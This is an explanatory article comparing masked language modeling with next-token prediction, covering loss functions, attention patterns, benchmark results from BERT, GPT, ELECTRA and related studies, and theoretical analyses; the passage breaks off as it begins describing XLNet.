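# Masked versus next-token pretraining: which gives better language representations, and why next-token prediction became standard

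## What do masked and next-token pretraining train a model to do?

A language model is a neural network that learns from text by predicting parts of it. Most learn in one of two ways. In masked language modeling (MLM), the model tries to recover hidden words in a passage from the visible words on both sides. In next-token prediction, also called causal language modeling (CLM), the model predicts each word from the words before it. BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018, is the best-known masked model. OpenAI's GPT series uses next-token prediction.

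Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues trained 38 models under matched conditions, then fine-tuned them by training them further on labelled examples of particular tasks (*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, 2025). The models pretrained with masking generally did better on tasks such as classifying sentences or finding answers in a passage. Yet the large language models behind today's chatbots learn by next-token prediction (Xiao and Zhu, *Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2026).

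Both methods are forms of pretraining, the long first phase of a model's training. Pretraining needs no human labels because the words the model must predict are already in the text. It can improve later performance substantially. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the T5 model, reports that a pretrained network answered 80.9% of questions about Wikipedia passages exactly right, compared with 50.3% for the same network trained only on the question-answering task.

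A model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. BERT's list has about 30,000 entries. The model turns each token into a vector, a row of numbers (768 in the smaller BERT), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. The final vectors are the model's representation of the text.

### One sentence, two losses

Both objectives score the model in the same way. At each scored position, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token. The loss is 0 if that probability is 1, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total loss.

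For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, the next-token loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLM}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

There is one term for every token, and each prediction depends only on earlier tokens. The masked loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

Here M is the set of hidden positions, and x̃ is the whole text with a placeholder at each of them. Only the hidden tokens contribute a term.

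Xiao and Zhu illustrate masking with the sentence "The early bird catches the worm", in which they hide "early" and "worm". If each word counts as one token, the two objectives treat the sentence like this:

| Token | Next-token prediction: words the model can use | Masked modeling: words the model can use |
|---|---|---|
| The | none (only a start marker) | no prediction |
| early | The | The, bird, catches, the |
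| bird | The early | no prediction |
| catches | The early bird | no prediction |
| the | The early bird catches | no prediction |
| worm | The early bird catches the | The, bird, catches, the |

In the row for "early", the masked model has the advantage. Almost anything can follow "The", so the next-token model has little context, while the masked model sees most of the proverb. In the row for "worm", the next-token model has a slight advantage because it sees all five preceding words, while the masked model sees only four, since "early" is hidden as well. A masked model can use words on both sides of the gap, but not the other hidden words.

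Suppose the masked model assigns "early" a probability of 0.5 and "worm" 0.9. Its loss on the sentence is 0.69 + 0.11, or about 0.8. The next-token loss sums six terms instead of two, so the totals are not comparable. The loss density, the share of positions where the model makes a prediction, is one third with masking in this example and 100% with next-token prediction.

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the tokens at random, a smaller share than in this example. They replaced 80% of those with the placeholder and 10% with a random token, and left the last 10% unchanged. The model had to predict the original token in all three cases. They used this mixture because the placeholder never appears in real text, so a model trained only on gaps in that form would face unfamiliar input during fine-tuning. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues later tried masking ratios from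 20% to 50%.

Xiao and Zhu point out that next-token prediction is a special case of masking in which everything to the right of a position is hidden and the model predicts the nearest hidden token.

### How attention enforces the rules

The two formulas fix which words a prediction may depend on. The network keeps to them through attention, the operation that moves information between positions. In the Transformer, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced and that nearly all these models use, each layer computes a new vector for every position as a weighted sum over positions. In simplified form,

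$$y_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j$$

where x_j is now the vector that enters the layer at position j and y_i is the vector that leaves it at position i. The network scores how relevant each position is to each other position and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. To stop position i from using position j, engineers set that score to minus infinity, and the weight becomes zero. (The literature calls this pattern of blocked positions an "attention mask", which has nothing to do with hiding words in the text.)

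Bidirectional attention lets every position use every other position, while causal attention blocks each position from using later ones. Causal attention therefore gives "bird" the same vector in "The early bird catches the worm" and "The early bird special ends at six", since the sentences differ only after that word. Bidirectional attention gives it a different vector in each sentence because it also uses the later words.

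Causal attention lets a network make all six next-token predictions in one pass. The vector at "bird" holds no information about "catches", so the model can't copy the word and has to predict it. With bidirectional attention, information about "catches" would already have reached that vector, and the model could copy it. Devlin and colleagues wrote that each word could indirectly "see itself". They solved this by hiding the words to be predicted, which is why bidirectional attention and masked training are so often used together.

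The main model families are also named for their attention patterns. An encoder, such as BERT, uses bidirectional attention and turns a text into vectors. A decoder, such as a GPT model, uses causal attention and can write text by repeatedly adding its own prediction to the input and predicting again. The original Transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues built for translation, is an encoder-decoder. Its encoder processes the source sentence, and its decoder uses the encoder's output to write the translation.

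A prefix language model applies bidirectional attention to the start of a text, like an encoder, and predicts the rest token by token, like a decoder. *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training* (Artetxe, Du and colleagues, 2022) gives one rule that covers all three attention patterns: position i may use position j only if j ≤ max(i, n), where n is the length of the bidirectional stretch. Attention is causal when n = 0 and bidirectional when n equals the full length. With n = 3 in the example sentence, "The", "early" and "bird" can all use one another, and the model predicts "catches", "the" and "worm" in turn.

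Span corruption is a form of masking that suits encoder-decoders, and T5 made it well known. T5's version hides 15% of the tokens and replaces each unbroken run of them with a single numbered placeholder. The decoder then writes out the missing runs in order. If the hidden words are "early bird" and "worm", the encoder's input is "The (gap 1) catches the (gap 2)", and the decoder's target is "(gap 1) early bird (gap 2) worm", followed by an end marker.

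### Objective, attention and context are separate choices

Masked training usually goes with bidirectional attention, but it can also be done with causal (left-to-right) attention. In *Unified Language Model Pre-training for Natural Language Understanding and Generation*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a single network on several objectives, mixed within each training batch, and used the attention pattern to control which words each prediction could draw on. One sixth of the time, the network filled in a hidden word using left-to-right attention. If the third of four words was hidden, for example, the network could use the first two but not the fourth. The T5 researchers varied architecture and objective more fully, training each of five architectures with span corruption and again with a language-modeling objective.

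Devlin and colleagues made the smaller BERT the same size as the first GPT, and the two networks are nearly identical apart from the attention pattern. But their training objectives also differ, and BERT was also trained to judge whether one sentence follows another. We therefore can't tell from BERT's higher scores whether the objective or the attention pattern is responsible.

Artetxe and colleagues distinguish bidirectional attention from bidirectional context. A network has bidirectional attention if some block of positions can all attend to one another. A prediction has bidirectional context if it can use words from both sides of the missing one. Models exist with every combination of the two.

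| Model | Bidirectional attention | Bidirectional context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | no | no |
| BERT | yes | yes |
| Prefix language model | yes, in the prefix | no |
| CM3 | no | yes |

CM3, a 2022 model, keeps causal attention but moves hidden stretches of text to the end. For example, "The early bird catches the worm" becomes "The early bird (gap) the worm", followed by "catches". The model can therefore use the words on both sides of the gap to predict "catches", even though it only attends to earlier text. A prefix language model, by contrast, lets words in the prefix attend to each other in both directions, but computes the loss only on the continuation, where each prediction depends on earlier text alone.

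### What "better" can mean

Researchers use "a better representation" in at least four senses, and a model can lead in one and trail in another.

The most common measure of representation quality is accuracy after fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues added one small output layer to BERT and then trained all the weights on each task, which took at most an hour on a single Google TPU, an AI chip. A good score means that the pretrained weights are a good starting point. Fine-tuning can even change the attention pattern. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fine-tuned every model with bidirectional attention, including those pretrained with causal attention.

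A stricter test freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a simple classifier on the vectors. The classifier can do well only if the vectors already contain the useful information in a form it can use.

Text embeddings are also used without a classifier, at least for tasks such as search. The model compresses a whole text into one vector, and a program compares texts by the angle between their vectors. The results can be very different from those with a classifier. *MTEB* (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022) averaged BERT's token vectors without any further training and compared them with GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context. With a simple classifier on top, BERT scored 61.7 and GloVe 57.3, but in search BERT scored 10.6 and GloVe 21.6. This is why most embedding models are trained further with contrastive learning, which pulls the vectors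 of matching texts together and pushes others apart.

Prompting tests a model by its output rather than its vectors, and doesn't change its weights. Xiao and Zhu give the example of a restaurant comment, "I love the food here. It's amazing!", to which the user adds "I'm" and lets the model continue. If the next word is "happy" or "glad", the comment counts as positive. A prompt may include no worked examples (zero-shot) or a few (few-shot). The choice of test can reverse a ranking. Artetxe and colleagues found that bidirectional attention helped in fine-tuning but hurt in zero-shot prompting.

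The same few tests recur in these comparisons. GLUE (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) averages scores over nine English tasks on single sentences or sentence pairs, such as judging sentiment or spotting paraphrases. The largest and most widely reported of these tasks is MNLI, which has about 393,000 training pairs. In MNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "I hate pigeons" entails "My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity."

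SQuAD (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) tests reading comprehension with 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Each answer is a span of text from the passage. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". Small gaps on GLUE and SQuAD mean little because scores vary between training runs. When the T5 researchers trained their baseline ten times from scratch, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.24 points on GLUE and 0.34 on SQuAD.

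In named-entity recognition, a model labels every token to show whether it belongs to the name of a person, place or organisation. The usual benchmark is the CoNLL news dataset.

*MS MARCO* (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016) tests search. It contains about a million real questions from the logs of Microsoft's Bing and 8.8 million web passages, and a model must rank the passages that answer a question above the rest. Human editors marked only some of the relevant passages, so a model can lose points for returning an unmarked passage that contains the answer.

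MTEB covers text embeddings in general. The 2022 version had 58 datasets in eight types of task, including search, clustering and sentence similarity. Its classification score comes from a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on frozen embeddings. *MMTEB* (2025) describes how an international collaboration extended it to more than 500 tasks and 1,000 languages, and *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls MTEB the de facto reference leaderboard. According to *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026), the updated English version has 41 datasets in seven task types and reports two averages, one weighting all datasets equally and the other weighting all task types equally. A model that is strong mainly in a type with many datasets therefore scores higher on the first.

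## What does each objective gain and lose in principle?

Masked training gives each prediction more context, while next-token training makes more predictions per text. Most theoretical arguments about the two objectives concern this tradeoff. Unlike next-token training, masked training also puts an artificial symbol into the text, and its predictions need not combine into a single probability for a whole sentence.

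### Context on both sides

In "the bank of the river", a causal network computes its vector for "bank" without using "river", while a bidirectional network can use it. Making the causal network bigger doesn't change this, because its vector at each position depends only on that word and the words before it.

How much a causal network loses by not seeing later words depends on the task. Named-entity recognition needs a good vector at every position, so a causal network is at a disadvantage wherever the clue comes after the word. A program that classifies a whole text can use the vector at the last position, which is computed from all the text. If "river" comes after "bank", the causal network can work out which kind of bank the text means when it reaches "river" and carry that forward, but it can't revise the vector at "bank".

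In a 1,000-token text with 15% of the tokens hidden, a masked model can use the 850 visible tokens for every prediction. A next-token model can use only the preceding tokens, which average 500 and range from one at the start of the text to 999 at the end.

Masked training, however, applies the loss only at hidden positions, so the vectors at visible words are trained only indirectly, through the information they supply for predicting hidden words. Predicting every word of a finished sentence also requires hiding one word at a time and running the network each time. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Accurate Deep Bidirectional Language Representations for Unsupervised Learning*, calculate that this takes computation of order n³ for n words, compared with n² for a causal model, which needs only one run.

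They also built a network that avoids the repetition. It predicts every word in one run from the words on both sides, and it needs no placeholder because its attention blocks each position from using its own word. Every layer has to draw on the original word vectors instead of the previous layer's output, since a neighbour's updated vector would contain information about the blocked word. On a 20-word sentence, the network took 9.85 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 125 milliseconds for a masked model of the same size. It also beat BERT by up to 8 points at judging sentence similarity without labelled training. A network can therefore use context from both sides and predict every word in one run, but only if its design is more restricted.

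### How many predictions a text yields

Next-token training makes 999 predictions on a 1,000-token text, one for every token but the first. Masked training at a 15% masking rate makes only 150, although the network processes all 1,000 tokens in both cases. Under BERT's recipe, about 15 of those 150 tokens are left unchanged, which makes them very easy to predict. A masked model can make as many predictions by passing over the text about seven times with different tokens masked, which takes about seven times the computation. Masking more tokens in each pass also adds predictions, but leaves less context for each one.

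Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022) separated these two effects in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* They split the masking ratio into a corruption rate, the share of tokens hidden, and a prediction rate, the share whose predictions count towards the loss. To predict fewer tokens than they hid, they left some hidden tokens out of the loss. To predict more, they used several copies of each text with different tokens hidden in each. They then fine-tuned the models, which had the BERT-large architecture, on five GLUE tasks. The table below shows scores for two of these tasks, MNLI and QNLI, in the second of which the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

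| Hidden | Predicted | Passes over each text | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 1 | 83.7 | 90.6 |
| 20% | 20% | 1 | 84.1 | 91.3 |
| 40% | 40% | 1 | 84.5 | 91.6 |
| 20% | 40% | 2 | 85.7 | 92.0 |
| 10% | 40% | 4 | 86.3 | 92.3 |
| 5% | 40% | 8 | 86.9 | 92.2 |

Results improved with more predictions and worsened with more corruption. When both rose from 20% to 40% in a single pass, the gain from extra predictions was slightly larger than the loss from missing context. The best results took more computation, since hiding 5% of tokens and predicting 40% requires eight passes. The differences between single-pass results are also small, and Wettig and colleagues did not have the resources to pretrain each model more than once.

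The best masking ratio rose with model size, from 15% at 51 million parameters to 20% at 124 million and 40% at 354 million. Wettig and colleagues suggest that a larger network can cope with the harder task. But Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling*, found that 40% did no better than 15%. They suspect that the higher ratio suits Wettig and colleagues' fast training recipe, which uses short texts and fewer steps.

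A model can learn useful representations from a task it mostly fails at. Masking 80% of tokens leaves little of a sentence. For example, "We study high masking rates for pre-training language models" might become "We high models". Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rose from 17.7 at 15% masking to 1,141 at 80%, which is about as uncertain as a choice among 1,141 equally likely tokens. After fine-tuning, the model pretrained at 80% still scored 80.8 on MNLI, compared with 84.2 for the model pretrained at 15% and 61.5 for a network with no pretraining. The limited context of many next-token predictions therefore doesn't prove that they are useless for learning representations.

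### ELECTRA's loss on every token

*ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) trains on every position while keeping bidirectional attention. A small masked model, the generator, fills 15% of the positions with plausible words. The main model, the discriminator, then classifies every token as original or replaced. If the generator turns "The early bird catches the worm" into "The early bird eats the worm", the discriminator should flag "eats" and pass the other five words. If the generator restores "catches", that word counts as original. Both networks train together, but only the discriminator is fine-tuned. Generators a quarter to half the size of the discriminator worked best.

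To find out where the gains came from, Clark and colleagues trained a series of intermediate models. All used bidirectional attention.

| Model | What fills the gaps | Task | Positions in the loss | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | mostly the placeholder | name the token | 15% | 82.2 |
| Replace MLM | generator's words | name the token | 15% | 82.4 |
| ELECTRA 15% | generator's words | original or replaced? | 15% | 82.4 |
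| All-Tokens MLM | generator's words | name the token | 100% | 84.3 |
| ELECTRA | generator's words | original or replaced? | 100% | 85.0 |

Removing the placeholder gained 0.2 points, which is within the usual variation between training runs. Extending the loss to all positions gained 1.9 points when the model had to predict each token's identity and 2.6 when it had to judge whether each token was the original. Loss density therefore explains most of ELECTRA's lead. This also weakens a common argument for next-token prediction, because a model can have a dense loss without causal attention.

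ELECTRA's advantage over BERT was largest in small models. With equal computation, a small ELECTRA scored 79.9 on GLUE and a small BERT scored 75.1. At the larger size, ELECTRA scored 89.0 and a BERT that Clark and colleagues trained with the same computation scored 87.2. They trained the small models until performance stopped improving, so faster learning can't be the whole explanation. They suspect that judging whether each word was replaced is easier for a small network than modelling the full range of words that could fill each gap, but they call for more analysis.

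ELECTRA learns less from each position than a count of positions suggests, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, while a choice among 30,000 tokens can carry almost 15. The type of prediction therefore matters as well as the number of predictions. In *Frustratingly Simple Pretraining Alternatives to Masked Language Modeling*, Yamaguchi, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2021) trained BERT-sized models for five days on simpler tasks. One model detected which words the researchers had shuffled. Its loss covered every token, yet it scored only 71.2 on GLUE, against 77.6 for masking. Another classified every token as shuffled, randomly replaced or original, and scored 79.2. A third predicted only the first character of each hidden token, at 15% of positions, and scored 76.7, nearly matching full masking. The shuffling task did better than masking in smaller networks, so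 the rankings depend on model size. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that a good task must be moderately hard and must teach something from every example.

Sparse losses may do the most harm in long documents, where a given position rarely receives a direct training signal. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, tested this by inserting an invented medical fact into French biomedical documents of 512 to 8,192 tokens. A simple classifier then judged from one frozen vector whether the fact was there. It was right 51.6% of the time for an encoder trained only with masking, and 62.2% for one that had spent most of its additional training on next-token prediction before returning to masking. The gap was widest when the fact was in the middle of the document. On the longest documents, accuracy for the masking-only encoder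 fell to 43%, which is worse than guessing if the two answers are equally common, so the test looks noisy. The results fit the argument that sparse losses do harm, but the next-token phase also changed the attention pattern, which may explain some of the gap.

### The placeholder that never appears again

Real text never contains the placeholder, so Devlin and colleagues replaced some of the words to be predicted with random words and left others unchanged. Wettig and colleagues found that this mixture did slightly worse on most tasks than the placeholder alone (84.3 against 84.5 on MNLI, for example). They concluded that fine-tuning adapts the model to text without placeholders anyway, and recommended using only the placeholder.

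Meng and colleagues argue that the placeholder has a lasting harmful effect because the network reserves part of its vector space for it. They ran five million tokens through RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with 768 numbers per vector, once with 15% of the tokens hidden and once with the complete text. At each layer, they measured the effective rank, which is the number of independent directions needed to capture 90% of the variation among the vectors. It was lower for the complete text at almost every layer, and the gap grew in the deeper layers. This means the network mostly didn't use some of its pretraining directions on real text. Fine-tuning then has to either train those directions from scratch on a small dataset or leave them unused.

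Meng and colleagues also offer a proof that this must happen. At the input, all placeholders share one vector and differ only in position, so they span few directions. At the output, they must span many, because their vectors are used to predict many different words. If the vectors of real words already covered all the directions that the placeholders use, attention would pull all the vectors towards a single direction, layer by layer, and the placeholders could not spread out. The placeholders must therefore have directions of their own.

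The proof covers only attention. It leaves out each layer's feed-forward parts and the residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so can preserve differences between vectors. The proof therefore doesn't establish the result for a complete Transformer, and the measurements are stronger evidence.

Their remedy, MAE-LM, keeps the placeholder out of the encoder, which processes only the visible tokens, each marked with its original position. A four-layer network, also with bidirectional attention, then takes the encoder's vectors and placeholders for the gaps and predicts the missing words. The researchers discard this second network after pretraining. MAE-LM scored 86.1 on GLUE, against 85.2 for their own RoBERTa trained on the same text. On SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD that includes questions the passage can't answer, it got 81.1% exactly right, against 78.3% for RoBERTa.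 The effective rank for real text also rose, closing the gap.

Several checks indicate that the gain comes from removing the placeholders from the encoder. Adding the second network but leaving the placeholders in the encoder gave 85.1, no better than ordinary masking. Putting more of the placeholders back into the encoder steadily lowered the scores. Filling the gaps with random real words also gave only 85.1, probably because wrong words spoil the context for every other prediction.

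The mismatch therefore seems to lower GLUE scores by about a point by Meng and colleagues' estimate, and by almost nothing by Clark and colleagues'. Both effects are smaller than that of loss density in the ELECTRA experiments. Next-token training needs no placeholder, but Meng and colleagues point out that it could have a milder form of the same problem if some tokens are common in the pretraining text and rare in later use. They did not test this.

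### A probability for the whole text

The chain rule of probability splits the probability of a text into one factor per token:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A next-token model outputs these factors. If it gives the six words of "The early bird catches the worm" probabilities of 0.1, 0.01, 0.2, 0.05, 0.6 and 0.8, it gives the sentence a probability of 0.0000048, or about one in 200,000. Its training loss on the sentence is the negative logarithm of that number. This is the model's exact probability for the sentence, though the model can still describe English badly. A single run is enough to compute it, and drawing words one at a time from the same factors produces sentences with exactly the probabilities the model assigns them.

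A masked model instead predicts a word from the other words in the sentence, and its predictions can contradict each other. *CONTESTS* (2024) gives an example with two-word sentences made only of "yes" and "no". Suppose a model gives the second word a 0.9 chance of being "yes" and, given that "yes", gives the first word a 0.9 chance of being "yes" too. The sentence "yes yes" then has a probability of 0.81. If the same model gives the first word a 0.1 chance of being "yes" and, given that "yes", gives the second word a 0.1 chance, the sentence has a probability of 0.01, and no single distribution over sentences fits both results.

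*Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) attributes the problem to masked models producing more probabilities than are needed to define a distribution over sentences. The toy language has four possible sentences whose probabilities must add up to one, so three numbers determine the whole distribution. A next-token model produces exactly three, one for the first word and one for the second word after each possible first word. A masked model that hides one word at a time produces four, two for each position. In general, a language with V words and sentences of length L needs V^L − 1 numbers. A next-token model produces exactly that many, while a masked model produces more, and nothing in the network ensures that the extra ones are consistent with the rest.

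The contradictions are not built into the objective. *CONTESTS* also notes that a masked model whose predictions came straight from counts of word sequences would be consistent, because all its answers would derive from the same counts. Real networks only approximate such answers and can make different errors in different contexts.

Researchers have tried to recover a proper probability distribution over sentences from BERT anyway. One method hides each word of a sentence in turn and adds up the log probabilities that the model gives the correct words. The sum ranks sentences usefully, but it is not itself a log probability. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) shows that making it one would require normalizing over every possible sentence, which is about 7 × 10²⁶ sentences for six tokens from a 30,000-token vocabulary.

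An early paper interpreted BERT as a Markov random field, a standard type of model with one joint distribution, and generated text by repeatedly masking words and having BERT fill them in. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (2022) argues that this procedure doesn't sample from that distribution. It describes BERT as a dependency network, in which each word is predicted from all the others and the separate predictions may not be consistent with any single joint distribution.

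If the predictions are consistent, they determine a joint distribution exactly, by a theorem stated in *Towards Probabilistically-Sound Beam Search with Masked Language Models* (2024). To compare two sentences, we turn one into the other by swapping one word at a time. At each swap, we divide the model's probability for the new word by its probability for the old one, given the other words at that point. The product of these ratios shows how much more likely the second sentence is than the first. If the predictions are inconsistent, the order of the swaps can change the answer, and researchers can only look for the joint distribution that fits the predictions most closely. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) did this and found that the fitted distribution occasionally predicted hidden words better than the original model, so at least some of the contradictions were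 errors.

These differences matter most for scoring and generating text, although a masked model can learn to generate text if it is trained at every masking ratio. They matter much less for the quality of the representations. Wettig and colleagues found that a model's perplexity on its pretraining task was a poor predictor of its scores after fine-tuning.

### Formal comparisons and their assumptions

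In *Look Ahead or Look Around?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024) try to prove which objective is better at what. They treat pretraining as filling in a table with a row for each context, a column for each target token, and the probability of each pairing in the cells. They replace the usual loss with a similar one that is easier to analyze, for which training amounts to compressing the table into vectors of limited size. They then freeze the vectors and train a linear classifier on them. The classifier's error has an upper limit that depends on the table's singular values, which measure how much of the table the compression loses. These values are small when many contexts are linked through shared targets.

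Masking creates more of these links, at least in a toy language that Zhang and colleagues construct. Each text belongs to a class, and each position in it has its own set of possible words for that class, which never occur elsewhere. A next-token model therefore learns nothing that connects contexts of different lengths, because they never share a target. A masked model predicts words at many positions from the same kind of context, which ties the groups together. For texts of length s and masking ratio ρ, the singular values that differ between the two objectives are 1 for next-token prediction and

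$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho\,(s-1)}}$$

for masking. With 100-token texts and 15% masking, that is about 0.24.

In real text, unlike in the toy language, words recur at every position, so next-token contexts of different lengths do share targets. The theory also leaves out cases where a context and its target word belong to different classes, even though words like "the" occur in texts of every class. The formula's value shrinks as the masking ratio rises, which implies that more masking is always better, but Wettig and colleagues found an optimal ratio, since hiding more words also leaves less context to predict from. The theory assumes that training finds the best possible vectors for each context, so it does not account for the attention pattern.

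Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training a model to predict one of the next two tokens instead of always the next one, which gives each context more varied targets. The average GLUE score rose from 74.1 to 76.0. In their comparison of similar-sized models, masking led next-token prediction by 7.7 points (80.5 against 72.8), so more varied targets probably explain only part of its advantage.

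Their second result concerns text generation. A masked model trained on 1,000-token texts with 15% masking always has 850 visible tokens, but it starts with none when it writes from scratch. For a simplified form of attention, they derive an upper limit on the masked model's error that grows with this difference in length. The limit for a next-token model contains only its training error. Comparing two upper limits doesn't prove that one model's actual error is larger, but they also tested the explanation by training a masked model with masking ratios varying between 15% and 30%, which gave it different amounts of context. Its perplexity on unseen text was 45.1, compared with 59.6 at a fixed 15% and 50.2 at a fixed 30%.

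## What convinced researchers in 2018–2020 that masking gives better representations?

Most of this theory came later. At the time, researchers relied on benchmark scores. BERT beat GPT on every GLUE task reported in the BERT paper, and the strongest models of 2019 either kept masking or used context from both sides in another way.

### Next-word and fill-in-the-blank training before BERT

Both objectives are older than neural networks for language. *The Objective Wars*, an essay on their history, traces next-token prediction to 1951, when Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next character of a passage. It traces masking to 1953, when Wilson Taylor blanked out every fifth word of a text and measured its difficulty by the share of blanks readers filled correctly. In 2013, one of the two versions of Google's word2vec used a similar idea to learn word vectors, predicting a word from the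 four words on each side and ignoring their order. But word2vec, like GloVe, gave each word a single vector regardless of context.

In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) pretrained a whole network on next-word prediction and then fine-tuned it. The network was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. They also tried a sequence autoencoder, which reads a text into one vector and then reproduces the text from it. On IMDB film reviews, the error rate was 13.5% without pretraining, 7.64% after next-word pretraining and 7.24% after autoencoder pretraining. (The 7.64% comes from the paper's results table; its text gives 8.98%.) Dai and Le suspected that next-word prediction was too short-sighted, since the network only needs to know enough to guess the next few words. Next-word pretraining did slightly better than the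 autoencoder on newsgroup emails, with 15.3% errors against 15.6%, but on single sentences from film reviews it did worse than no pretraining.

A next-word model also can't use the words to the right of the word it is representing. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, February 2018) addressed this with ELMo, which paired two LSTMs, one predicting each word from the words before it and the other from the words after it. Peters and colleagues joined the two vectors for each word, froze the weights and fed the result into existing systems for particular tasks. On SQuAD, this raised a strong system's F1 score, which gives partial credit when the predicted answer overlaps the correct one, from 81.1 to 85.8. It raised the score on named-entity recognition from 90.15 to 92.22. But the two LSTMs worked separately, so neither could use the other's context while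 computing its own vectors.

GPT followed in June 2018. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a 12-layer Transformer with causal attention. They trained it to predict the next token on more than 7,000 unpublished books, chosen for their long unbroken stretches of text, and fine-tuned the whole network for each task with one added output layer. GPT set new records on 9 of the 12 datasets they tried and scored 72.8 on GLUE, where the previous best was 68.9. Its average over eight of the tasks was 74.7, compared with 59.9 without pretraining and 69.1 with an LSTM in place of the Transformer.

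### BERT's lead over GPT

Four months later, the larger BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE, 7.7 points above GPT, but it had about three times as many parameters. The smaller BERT, which Devlin and colleagues matched to GPT in size, is a fairer comparison. The averages below leave out WNLI, a GLUE task with known flaws in its construction.

| | GPT | Smaller BERT | Larger BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 110 million | 110 million | 340 million |
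| Words of pretraining text | 0.8 billion | 3.3 billion | 3.3 billion |
| Words per training step | 32,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 |
| GLUE average | 75.1 | 79.6 | 82.1 |
| MNLI | 82.1 | 84.6 | 86.7 |
| RTE | 56.0 | 66.4 | 70.1 |

At equal size, the masked model led the next-token model by 4.5 points on average and by 2.5 on MNLI. Its largest lead was 10.4 points on RTE, an entailment task like MNLI but with only about 2,500 training examples.

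Even in this comparison, BERT's advantage over GPT could have several causes. Both models trained for a million steps, but BERT used batches four times as large and drew on four times as much text, including Wikipedia. BERT also learned during pretraining to use the special tokens that separate two sentences, while GPT was first trained on them in fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues picked the best fine-tuning learning rate for each task, while Radford and colleagues used the same one for most tasks. BERT was also pretrained on a second task, next-sentence prediction, in which it predicted whether one passage followed another.

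### BERT retrained left to right

Devlin and colleagues tried to isolate the cause with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time. They retrained the smaller BERT without next-sentence prediction, and then again as a left-to-right model with causal attention and next-token prediction. They kept the text, size and fine-tuning procedure the same.

| Model | MNLI | QNLI | MRPC | SST-2 | SQuAD (F1) |
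|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
| Masking only | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| Left to right | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 77.8 |
| Left to right, plus a two-way LSTM | 82.1 | 84.1 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 84.9 |

The advantage of masking is the gap between the second and third rows. It was largest on SQuAD, at 10.1 points, and on MRPC, a paraphrase task with about 3,500 training pairs, at 9.0. It was 1.8 points on MNLI, 0.6 on QNLI and 0.5 on SST-2, a sentiment task. Much of BERT's gain on QNLI came from next-sentence prediction instead.

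Scores fell most on SQuAD because the model has to score each passage word as a possible start or end of the answer. Fine-tuning adds a start vector and an end vector. The model compares each passage word's vector with both and chooses the span with the highest combined score. If the question is "What catches the worm?" and the passage is "The early bird catches the worm", the answer starts at "The". A causal network computes its vector for "The" from only the question and that word, before it reaches "catches", while a bidirectional network can use the whole sentence. Sentence classification mostly avoids this problem because it can use the last vector, which a causal network computes from the whole input.

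The last row of the table supports this explanation. Devlin and colleagues added an untrained LSTM that reads in both directions on top of the left-to-right model, so that each word's vector could draw on later words during fine-tuning. The SQuAD score rose from 77.8 to 84.9, recovering 7 of the 10 lost points. Most of the SQuAD deficit therefore came from missing context at the output, which fine-tuning could largely repair, though the extra LSTM also made the network bigger. Scores on the GLUE tasks stayed the same or fell with the LSTM added.

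The ablation is much better evidence than the comparison with GPT because its models have the same data, size and number of training steps. However, it changes both the objective and the attention pattern at once. Devlin and colleagues also kept causal attention during fine-tuning, because removing it lowered scores. They addressed the concern that a masked model would learn slowly because it predicts only 15% of tokens. The masked model took slightly longer to converge, but its MNLI accuracy overtook the left-to-right model's almost immediately.

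### XLNet: next-token prediction in random orders

*XLNet* (Yang, Dai et al., 2019) argued that BERT's success came from two-sided context, and that a model could use this context without masking. It objected to the placeholder that BERT substitutes for hidden words. It also objected that BERT predicts each hidden word separately. If "New" and "York" are both hidden in "New York is a city", BERT predicts "York" from "is a city", without using "New".

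Their alternative is permutation language modeling. For each text, the program draws a random order z of its positions, and the model predicts the tokens in that order:

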